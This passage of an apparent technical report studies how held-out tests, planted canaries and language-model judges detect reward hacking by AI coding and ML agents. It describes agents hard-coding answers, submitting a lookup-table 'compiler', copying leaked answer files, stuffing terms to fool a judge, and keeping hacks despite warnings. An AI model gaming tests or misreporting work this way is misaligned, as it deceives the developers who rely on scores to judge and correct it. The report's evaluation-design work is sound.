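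Using data from the test domain to choose the model would avoid the problem, but then the test domain would no longer be unseen. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, notes that earlier studies often didn't specify how they chose their settings, and that some may have used test data. Their results may therefore overstate how well the models work in new domains.

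Wen and colleagues describe an even clearer failure of validation data in models that learn to drive by imitating people. These models predict the driver's next action from recent camera images. A human driver usually does almost the same thing from one moment to the next, so a model can do well by inferring the last action from the images and repeating it. Models that see several past images often get better training and validation scores than models that see only the current one, but they fail when they control a car, and some stop at a red light and never start again.

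Recorded drives hide the shortcut of copying the last action because the last action in them is always a human's. If the driver has just started moving, a model that copies the last action will also predict movement. On the road, the model copies its own actions, so once it has stopped, it keeps predicting that it should stay still. The model has to control the car during the test to reveal this, so holding out more recorded drives, or drives from another city, would not help.

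### When changed test data reveal nothing

The strongest evidence against worrying about shared shortcuts is that models with higher ordinary test scores also score higher on many test sets that researchers have built from changed data. This happened with Recht and colleagues' new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line." Where it holds, a gate with an ordinary holdout will usually choose the model that is also better under the new conditions.

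Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments support the same conclusion. They compared nine training methods on seven collections of domains and found that careful ordinary training performed as well as the best methods designed for new domains. If shortcuts had seriously hurt performance in these tests, methods designed to avoid them should have done better.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, offer another explanation, that most of these test sets don't change the shortcuts in a way that hurts the models relying on them. They derived the conditions under which a change in the data reveals that a model relies on a misleading feature, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed accuracy on the line. By their account, those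 benchmarks can't be used to judge whether a model is robust to misleading features.

This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy on the line proves shortcuts are rare, but it doesn't prove that they are common. Relying on a shortcut may do little practical harm if the benchmark reflects the changes a model will really face and the shortcut keeps working through them. The chest tube example shows why we shouldn't be too quick to assume that a shortcut is harmless.

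An average over a whole test set can also hide a reversal in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of similar examples on which accuracy on the line fails. They found groups where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse, and these sometimes covered more than half of the changed test set. Because they looked for such groups deliberately, we can't infer from the groups' size how often a new situation will reverse the ranking of two models.

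Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the benchmark study, repeats its advice to prefer test sets without accuracy on the line and to be wary of averages across datasets. However, the absence of accuracy on the line is not enough to show that a test exposes shortcuts, because a test with noisy labels, or one that measures a different ability, could also produce scores unrelated to those on the ordinary test.

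A drop in scores on new test data can be ambiguous. If every model in a comparison relies equally on the same shortcut, they will all lose about the same number of points when it stops working, and their ranking won't change. That shared drop would be the only sign of the shortcut, and a harder test could cause the same drop.

HANS and the reversed colours of ColoredMNIST avoid much of this uncertainty because their designers knew which shortcut they wanted to make fail. A model that uses only word overlap must get every misleading pair in HANS wrong. Data from a new hospital or a new collection of photographs may not break the shortcut a model uses. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events that disrupt the usual relationships in data, such as a pandemic, because they can provide realistic tests without constructed examples.

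## Three benchmarks that compare visible and held-out scores of AI agents

Three recent benchmarks use held-out tests to find AI agents that score well without doing the task, but they build those tests differently. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) holds out test cases at random. *SpecBench* holds out tests of a different type from the visible ones. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants a shortcut in the data the agent can see and leaves it out of the hidden data.

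In all three benchmarks, the agent works on one program at a time and can run the visible tests on it any number of times. The held-out tests are further tests of the same program, whereas KARMA's gate holds out whole tasks.

### A random share of the test cases

EvilGenie uses 154 difficult programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent gets a folder containing the problem statement, a template for its solution, some test cases with the expected answers, and a script that runs them. The agent has ten minutes and can read or change any of these files. Gabor and colleagues hold out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to 10, and do not tell the agent they exist.

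An agent has two main ways to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. It can hard-code the answers by writing them into its program or having the program read them from the test file. Or it can write a heuristic solution, which has some real structure but does not solve the general problem. For example, the program might solve small inputs by brute force and print 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Hard-coded answers are an item-specific exploit, so they should fail on new cases. Printing 0 is a shared shortcut if 0 is also right for most held-out cases.

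Nine of the problems have faulty tests, which reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's results on the other 145 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
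| Hard-coded | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

Of the 70 programs that passed the visible tests, seven (10%) were hard-coded or heuristic. The held-out cases exposed four of the seven and missed the other three, which were all heuristic. Accepting only programs that also passed the held-out cases would have cut the share of hard-coded or heuristic programs to about 5%.

Gabor and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, and Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three agents and all 154 problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hard-coded, three were heuristic and four were honest attempts. Of the honest attempts, three were too slow and one missed an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test. Gabor and colleagues count these four as false positives, which is right if the aim is to find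 cheating. But a check meant to accept only working programs should still reject them.

Ten held-out cases are also too few to reliably catch a heuristic that rarely fails. A program that gives the wrong answer on 5% of cases has about a 60% chance of passing all ten. More cases of the same kind would help catch that program, but not one that fails only on inputs the test suite never includes. Gabor and colleagues attribute the three missed heuristics to a poor spread of test cases in the original problem set, and a random split gives the holdout the same poor spread.

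On the nine problems with faulty tests, agents hard-coded answers far more often, in nine of 27 attempts. Eight of those nine passed the visible tests, and three of the eight also passed the held-out cases. Agents often combine hard-coded answers with a real algorithm, which can handle many of the new cases.

Language-model judges did better. Gabor and colleagues gave each judge the problem statement and the final program, but not the test results, and asked whether the program was a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human reviewers every time, and GPT-5 made one error, calling a legitimate program a heuristic. The judges were less reliable on the faulty problems, where GPT-5 wrongly flagged two programs and missed two.

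These results come from only 12 confirmed cases among 308 solutions. The human reviewers concentrated on solutions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that escaped every method would probably not be counted as a miss. Contest programs are short and have a clear purpose, so they may be unusually easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which judges did substantially worse on fixes to real codebases than on contest problems.

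They found the held-out cases so much less useful than the judges that they dropped the cases when testing newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They still consider held-out cases useful as a first filter for blatant hacks. Tests usually cost less to run than a language model, and text hidden in a program cannot sway their results.

### Anthropic's hidden tests and its classifier

Gabor and colleagues compare their results with figures for several models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic collected coding problems on which its earlier models tended to cheat, and used an automatic classifier to judge whether a model had hacked each problem. For a subset of the problems, Anthropic also had hidden tests, made by randomly altering the visible ones. A solution counted as a hack if it was written for the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.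 For Claude Sonnet 4, the classifier found hacks in 14% of cases and the hidden tests in 5%.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, adds two smaller models to the comparison.

| Model | Hack rate by classifier | Hack rate by hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 5% |
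| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% |

The hidden tests gave a lower rate than the classifier for every model except Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 4, the rate was about a third of the classifier's. We can't tell from this gap how many hacks the hidden tests missed, because the two columns don't cover the same problems and the classifier may have flagged honest work. Gabor and colleagues complain that Anthropic gives few details of the classifier and no figures for its accuracy.

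Some of the difference may come from failed attempts to cheat. In EvilGenie, two of Claude's three hard-coded programs for the sound problems failed even the visible tests. A classifier can count such attempts, but a check for programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones misses them. This is a problem for measuring how often a model tries to cheat, but much less of one for a gate, which would reject these programs for failing the visible tests.

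Both columns show far less hacking after Sonnet 3.7, and less again in the 4.5 models. The two methods rank Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differently, but those models are too close for either ranking to mean much. So in this case, hidden tests that probably miss many hacks are still useful for comparing models that hack at very different rates.

Anthropic has another test that needs no holdout. It gives models problems that nobody can solve honestly, so any apparent solution is a hack. Sonnet 4.5, which has a 1% rate in the table above, hacked 53% of these problems when the prompt did not discourage hacking. An online summary of a 2026 system card, *Section 4a*, gives a rate of 37.5% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered reward hacking in a review of the model's training data.

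### Tests that combine features

The figures for GPU code and contest algorithms earlier in this report came from an early version of SpecBench. In the full benchmark, agents write 30 much larger programs, each from a specification. The smallest is a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

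The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group rows. A held-out test might join two tables, group the result by a column, and then filter the groups. The specification given to the agent requires these combinations and states that people will use the program this way. The reference version of each program passes both sets of tests.

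*SpecBench* calls the difference between the two scores the reward hacking gap:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c).$$

Here $c$ is the program the agent wrote, $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests it passes, and $s_{\text{test}}$ is the share of held-out tests it passes. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. The agent had written separate code for each feature. These pieces did not share information about columns, so the grouping code could not find a column that the joining code had introduced.

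If SpecBench had instead held out a random sample of its single-feature tests, it would have missed this fault, because code written feature by feature could have passed those too. Testing the features together works like a blocked split, because code that treats each feature separately scores much lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones.

SpecBench's most striking hack came from Codex, which had to write a compiler for the C programming language. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the stored answers. This scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Even a random holdout would have exposed the hack, because the submission could not have compiled any new program.

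The same search had already produced a real 7,900-line compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. But the search selected programs by their visible scores, so it kept the lookup table and discarded the compiler.

Nearly every combination of agent and search method reached a visible score close to the maximum, while the held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was 43–48 points under all three search methods. Codex had its largest gap with one of these methods, Karpathy's research loop, which keeps the program with the best visible score so far. We would expect this if choosing by visible score favours programs that exploit the visible tests. But OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with a tree search that explores several versions of the program, so the effect of keeping the best scorer depends on the agent.

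The gap also grew with the size of the reference program, both on average and at the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. For the 90th percentile, the main text of SpecBench gives an increase of about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, and the abstract gives 28. The fitted line has an $R^2$ of 0.21, so program size accounts for only a modest part of the variation.

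### Gaming or incompetence

Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, as judged by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. SpecBench interprets this as more reward hacking by weaker models. But we would see the same pattern if weaker models were simply worse at writing programs whose parts work together. When every visible score is near 100%, the gap is approximately

$$\Delta \approx 1 - s_{\text{test}},$$

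which is just the share of held-out tests the program fails.

A program can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones without any reward hacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program gets each feature right 95% of the time, each visible test checks one feature, and a held-out test passes only if five independent features all work. The program will score 95% on the visible tests and $0.95^5$, or 77%, on the held-out ones, a gap of 18 points. If a weaker model's program gets each feature right 90% of the time, it will score 90% and 59%, a gap of 31 points. Larger programs may also have larger gaps because their tests can involve more features.

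As SpecBench argues, the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that truly meets the specification will pass both the visible and held-out tests. An honest but imperfect program may still score lower on the held-out tests, because they combine features and are harder to pass. In the equation for the gap between search and held-out scores, part of SpecBench's gap therefore comes from a difference in true success, and only the rest comes from unearned credit.

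Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, is close to a controlled test of the objection. Its developers used a different suite of over 900 programs, and nobody had tuned it on SpecBench's visible tests. There was still a gap of 14.5 points between its scores on the visible tests (97.8%) and the held-out ones (83.3%). Almost all of the failures were on invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The developers' suite contained only valid programs.

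This is evidence that a gap can come from something the developers never tested. It is weaker evidence that human-guided development can also produce reward hacking, which is how SpecBench interprets it, because the compiler could not have been exploiting SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler may still have come to rely on what its own test suite failed to check. The agents' median gap on the same task was much larger, at 55 points, so untested behavior alone doesn't explain their results.

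SpecBench includes an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. It adds tests of combined features to the visible set, which gives agents a reason to make the features work together. The gap should then shrink if it came from agents neglecting whatever the visible tests did not reward. On the database task it fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, which suggests that those combinations were too difficult for the agents even when the tests rewarded them. The fall on the database task is hard to interpret, because a gap can also shrink when the enlarged visible set is harder to pass.

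SpecBench sorts the programs by type of failure and finds that deliberate exploits are rare. Features that don't work together and neglected edge cases are much more common, and SpecBench accepts that the database with separate pieces of code was not a deliberate hack. The objection is therefore largely right about the typical gap, though it can't explain the lookup table. The gap is best understood as measuring how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, whatever the cause.

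The cause of a failure may not matter for a pass/fail decision. A database that fails 65% of realistic queries should not pass, whether its author cheated or couldn't do better. The held-out score would be a better basis for the decision than the gap between visible and held-out scores, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. This happened with some of the agents' programs on the compiler task. The held-out score would also have ranked the real compiler above the lookup table.

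### A planted shortcut

BAITBENCH comes closer to isolating unearned credit. Its visible and hidden data are about equally hard without the shortcut, so an agent that ignores the shortcut should score about the same on both. The agent writes a program that learns from a table of training data, and tries to improve its score on a public test set. Prasad and colleagues then score the final program on hidden data that lack the shortcut. The benchmark has three tasks, each with 50 numerical features and versions with 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows.

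In the entity-overlap task, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent can see which one. The quantity to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the row's features $x$, and a model can learn the weights $\beta$ from the training data. The second term, $b_e$, is an offset shared by every row from entity $e$. It is unrelated to the features, so a model can learn it only from other rows of the same entity. Each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test set. The hidden data contain only new entities.

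About 40% of the variation in $y$ comes from the features, 40% from the offsets and 20% from noise. If we set the variance of $y$ to 1, we can calculate the typical error of three strategies. We assume that the agent has learned the weights exactly, and we ignore the tiny differences in features between rows of one entity.

| Strategy | Typical error, public test | Typical error, hidden data |
|---|---|---|
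| Use only the features | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Predict the average of the entity's four training rows, or the overall average for a new entity | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Use the features, and add an estimated offset for known entities | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The honest strategy doesn't explain the offset or the noise, so its error is $\sqrt{0.4+0.2}$, or 0.77, on either set. Averaging four rows reveals the offset. The remaining error comes from the noise in the new row, plus a quarter as much variance from the average, which gives $\sqrt{0.2+0.05}$, or 0.50. A new entity has no earlier rows to average, and the averaging strategy has discarded the features that would have helped.

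A gate using the public test would rank the entity average well above the honest model, even though the entity average does worse on new entities. The public test would also give no reason to choose the third strategy over the entity average, although the third strategy does as well as the honest model on hidden data. The public test behaves like a random split of the forest plots, and the hidden data like a blocked split.

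In the near-duplicate task, rows have no identifier, but each public test row has four almost identical rows in the training data with the same answer. A program can copy the answer from the nearest match. In the third task, the agent has to predict random coin flips. As with Dwork and colleagues' random labels, any reliable gain comes from fitting the public answers, and fresh rows from the same source are enough to reveal it. Revealing the shortcuts in the other two tasks requires new entities or rows without duplicates.

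### How much of it was cheating

Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents, in 180 runs each. Two language-model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, checked each final solution for reward hacking. On average, they flagged 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% on entity overlap, 72.5% on near-duplicates and 16.3% on the coin flips. The rate for individual agents ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments at all, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

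On the two tasks with numerical predictions, the median gap between hidden and public error was 1.005 for solutions judged to be hacks and 0.012 for the others. (These errors are in the tasks' own units, so we can't compare them directly with the table above.) The two groups were almost bound to differ, because the judges had seen the hidden scores and were instructed to report a hack if a solution showed the expected drop on the hidden data. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison a coherence check, not independent validation of the judges' verdicts.

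The instructions also covered solutions with nothing suspicious in the code. Both judges reported a hack in 681 runs, and in 409 of these at least one judge found the exploit in the submitted program. The judges based the other 272 reports on less direct evidence, such as the scores or the record of the agent's work. A run can fall into this group even if the agent didn't intend to exploit anything. For example, rows from one entity have nearly identical features, so a flexible model can learn the offsets without using the identifier, much as the forest model in central Africa learned location without coordinates.

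Whether looking up an entity is cheating also depends on the instructions. Half of the runs used a basic prompt that asked for the lowest possible error. It banned several things, such as using the public test answers for training, but it did not ban using an entity's training rows. Using those rows can be good practice, for example when a shop uses its existing customers' past spending to predict what they will spend next month. Prasad and colleagues know that the hidden data contain only new entities, but an agent with the basic prompt had no way to know that.

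The other half of the runs provide firmer evidence, because an agent that looked up entities in these runs was violating its instructions. The prompt warned agents not to rely on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or similar shortcuts, and told them not to keep a solution that seemed to depend on one. The hack rate was 54.0% with this warning and 60.2% without it.

The verdicts do not seem to depend on which model Prasad and colleagues used as a judge. A third judge, GLM-5.2, which comes from a different model family than any of the agents, found hacks in 59.5% of runs. The original judges agreed less with people, each matching the human verdict on 19 of 25 clearly labeled cases, most of which were chosen because they were difficult.

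EvilGenie provides better evidence than BAITBENCH that a judge can find hacks a holdout misses, because its judges had no held-out scores. BAITBENCH provides better evidence of what a well-chosen holdout can reveal, because it controls exactly where the shortcut works. Neither benchmark uses the same runs to compare a shortcut-free holdout with judges that have no held-out scores.

### The effect of a warning

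The 6.2-point drop after the warning was an average, and the effect varied widely between agents. GPT-5.4 hacked 24.4 points less often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.9 points less often. The changes for the other five agents, including an 8.3-point rise for DeepSeek V4 Pro, were too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

Prasad and colleagues also matched runs that differed only in the prompt. Among 552 pairs on which the judges agreed, the agent hacked with both prompts in 282, only without the warning in 55, and only with the warning in 27.

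When the agent hacked both times, the warning often changed how it described its solution. The share of these agents that openly questioned their method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, but they submitted it anyway. A developer who read their reports would learn about some of the exploits, though a gate that used only the public score would still accept these solutions.

Asking agents to judge their own experiments did not reliably reduce reward hacking either. Prasad and colleagues had four agents label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, and told them never to keep one they had marked invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the hack rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it. The early version of SpecBench asked agents to review their search for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. With this review, the hack rate fell from 78.5%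 to 59.1% on GPU code but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on contest algorithms.

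## When held-out tasks share a grader or an environment

Developers may hold out random cases, a whole repository or tests that combine features, but they usually run the held-out tasks in the same software environment as the other tasks, ask for answers in the same format and score them with the same grader. A flaw in any of these is a shortcut in both sets, however developers divide the tasks. The unearned credit raises both scores, so it cancels out of the gap between them.

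NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that tests other developers' models, found that models with internet search were looking up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Held-out questions from the same website would have been just as easy to look up. NIST also warns that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that uses the intended method scores lower.

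### Leaked answers

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running self-improving agents on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. Language models repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions, and the software kept the versions that scored well. In early runs, the agents could read files, and their workspace still held result files from earlier evaluations that contained the expected answers. Some agents found these files and copied the answers.

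These runs scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases. After Wahi deleted the old results and removed the file tools, the same skill scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). On all six test sets where Wahi made this comparison, scores were 100% with the leak and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it, so a gate could not have distinguished poor instructions from good ones while the leak was in place.

These agents found the answers in a file rather than memorising them, so their method worked on any case whose answer was in the file, even though each answer fits only one case. They would also have scored 100% on a random holdout from the same 47 cases. That holdout could have exposed the leak only if the old results had covered the training cases and no others.

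The 31.9-point difference may overstate the unearned credit, because taking away the file tools can also hinder honest work. In one clean environment, four cases timed out after the instructions told the agent to open a reference file it could no longer read. Wahi also ran each test only once, with models from a single family.

A mistake in the test set revealed the leak. One of the 47 cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening passage as a fatal violation. An agent following the contract correctly would not give that answer, so a perfect agent should have scored 46. However, the agents that read the leaked answers passed that case.

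Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. A perfect score on the whole set triggers an audit. Auditing any pass on a canary would probably work better, because an agent that copied nearly every answer but got one ordinary case wrong would score below 100% and avoid the audit. A canary works in either the training data or the holdout, and using one doesn't require guessing how an agent might reach the answers. Anthropic's unsolvable coding problems, mentioned earlier, rely on the same logic. But an agent that flatters a lenient judge without seeing the expected answer could still fail the canary and go undetected, as could one that recognised the canary and failed it on purpose.

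### Faults in the scoring

Several of Wahi's other failures involved no leaked answers. One judge, which compared an agent's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's, gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation contained those terms. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent got no better at finding the problems. We expect a similar rise on any new contracts that this judge scores.

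Another fault was in the software that processed a judge's replies. An optimiser was editing a code-quality judge to bring its ratings closer to human ratings, and one edit replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's own ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the broken version.

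Wahi's best evidence of a real improvement comes from a set of 100 contract cases, where one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. They count against memorisation, but an edit that exploited the judge would also raise both rates by similar amounts. The held-out gain is also only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set could move the result by one.

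A judge can also be much less accurate than its developers think. Wahi tuned one until it gave the same rating as senior engineers on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. This is ordinary overfitting, and held-out human ratings would have revealed it. The size of the drop is uncertain because 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Also, engineers had rated only those 15 directories. A model tuned to imitate them had rated the other 39, so the 51.9% partly measures agreement between two models.

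### Formats that reward guessing

A multiple-choice test gives credit for lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses among $m$ options on the rest, its expected score is

$$S = K + \frac{1-K}{m}.$$

Suppose an agent knows 40% of the answers on a five-option test and leaves the rest blank. An edit that tells it to guess would raise its score from 40% to 52%, on average, without teaching it anything. The agent would keep that advantage on new questions, and even on a new subject, as long as the format stayed the same and wrong answers weren't penalized.

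Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, using reinforcement learning on multiple-choice logic questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training also strengthened faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right option. To find such reasoning, they calculated how a model's weights would have to change to make each response more likely. They compressed these changes into short "fingerprints" and sorted them into two clusters. A language model, standing in for a human expert, then read 16 responses from each cluster and decided which cluster contained the hacking.

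They used this method to select responses for further training, keeping only those with a right answer and apparently honest reasoning. The resulting model scored 53.5% on the test set, compared with 48.3% for a model trained on randomly selected responses with right answers, and 45.6% before this training. The test set has 230 questions, so the lead over random selection is only 12 questions. The test also uses the same format, so all three scores include some lucky guesses.

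A holdout would have been some help here. During ordinary training, accuracy climbed on the training questions but stagnated on the test questions, which shows that part of the gain did not carry over to new questions. But the test score included credit for guessing throughout.

Free-form answers avoid this problem, but a program then has to pick the final answer out of the response. In a small 2026 experiment, a model with half a billion parameters trained on 100 school maths problems. The same function extracted the model's answers, set the reward and calculated the reported accuracy. It counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, even in the middle of a calculation. In a separate check of 500 responses, the function accepted 192, and a language-model judge rated 57 of those wrong.

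Training with this reward raised accuracy on held-out problems from 37.7% to 49.8%, as measured by the same function. The judge scored a different set of 50 problems and marked 23 answers right both before and after training. Part of this disagreement may arise because the judge scored the model's most likely answer to each problem, while the function scored randomly sampled answers. In another run, which rewarded only the layout of the answer, the share of responses with the right layout rose from 43.8% to 100% and accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Each training run was done only once, with a single random seed, so the study shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

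### Reward models under optimisation

A learned grader, such as a reward model, has unintended flaws that an optimiser can find. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when language models are optimised against such a grader. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model supplied the "gold" score instead. Smaller reward models, trained to predict its preferences, served as proxies. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

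At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. With more optimisation it fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data did better, but the gold score still rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later research found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

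Best-of-$n$ sampling shows why held-out prompts don't help when the grader stays the same. It doesn't change the language model, so the model has no training prompts to memorise. For each new prompt, it picks whichever of the $n$ answers the proxy scores highest, even when that score is too high. A developer who graded the chosen answers with the proxy would see the same inflated result on any set of similar prompts.

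One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, by fine-tuning the models from five pretraining runs (the first, general stage of training) five separate times each. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but their scores differed far more on answers that one of them had selected as best. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model also overrated those answers, while models from other runs scored them much lower. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in other kinds of model.

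Averaging reward models helped in a summarisation task, where a separate evaluator preferred the selected summaries to the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a group that shared one pretraining run, and 90% with a group from five runs. But all the models in a group shared some errors. In one task, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data, because the reward models all scored lists higher. A larger evaluator trained on the same preference data also detected less reward hacking than one that had never seen those data.

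### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers in 2026 often use general language models as judges, and adding a judge from another company is a natural precaution. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much this helps. They gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers, each with a trusted label for the better one. The judges were right 91–93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

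These figures imply an error rate of about 8.3%. The table below shows the results expected from them per 1,000 pairs. The numbers in brackets are what independent errors would produce.

| | Second judge right | Second judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First judge right | 887 (841) | 30 (76) |
| First judge wrong | 30 (76) | 53 (7) |

With independent errors, the second judge would correct 76 of the first judge's 83 mistakes. In fact it corrects about 30. If two judges have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

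$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

Making both judges more accurate shrinks the first term, but the second term remains unless their errors stop coinciding.

Some of the 53 joint errors may be labeling mistakes. If 2% of the labels (20 pairs) were wrong, judges this accurate would appear to err together on most of those pairs. Excluding them would reduce the overlap but not eliminate it.

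A weaker judge makes more errors, but they are more independent of a leading judge's. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the formula above, such a judge would correct about 46 of the leading judge's 83 mistakes, more than another leading judge would. But it would also dispute about 300 of the 917 correct verdicts, so a gate that required both judges to agree would reject a lot of good work.

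Adding more judges brings little once their errors overlap. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. People also disagreed about many of these items, but difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained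 only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Judges of a different design can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict, without written reasoning. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

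Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may have followed conventions missing from the scoring criteria. If so, no judge could have known those conventions, because every judge worked from the same criteria. The shared flaw would then be in the criteria, and replacing the judge would not fix it.

### A second grader under optimisation

Those comparisons used answers that nobody had optimised to fool a judge. When a model trains against one judge, some of what it learns may work only on that judge, so a second judge can be more useful than the table suggests. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), tricks that a model had learned against some judges partly fooled a judge from another family, while tricks learned against a weaker judge hardly did. A stronger second judge can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026),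 a model with 8 billion parameters learned patterns that misled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

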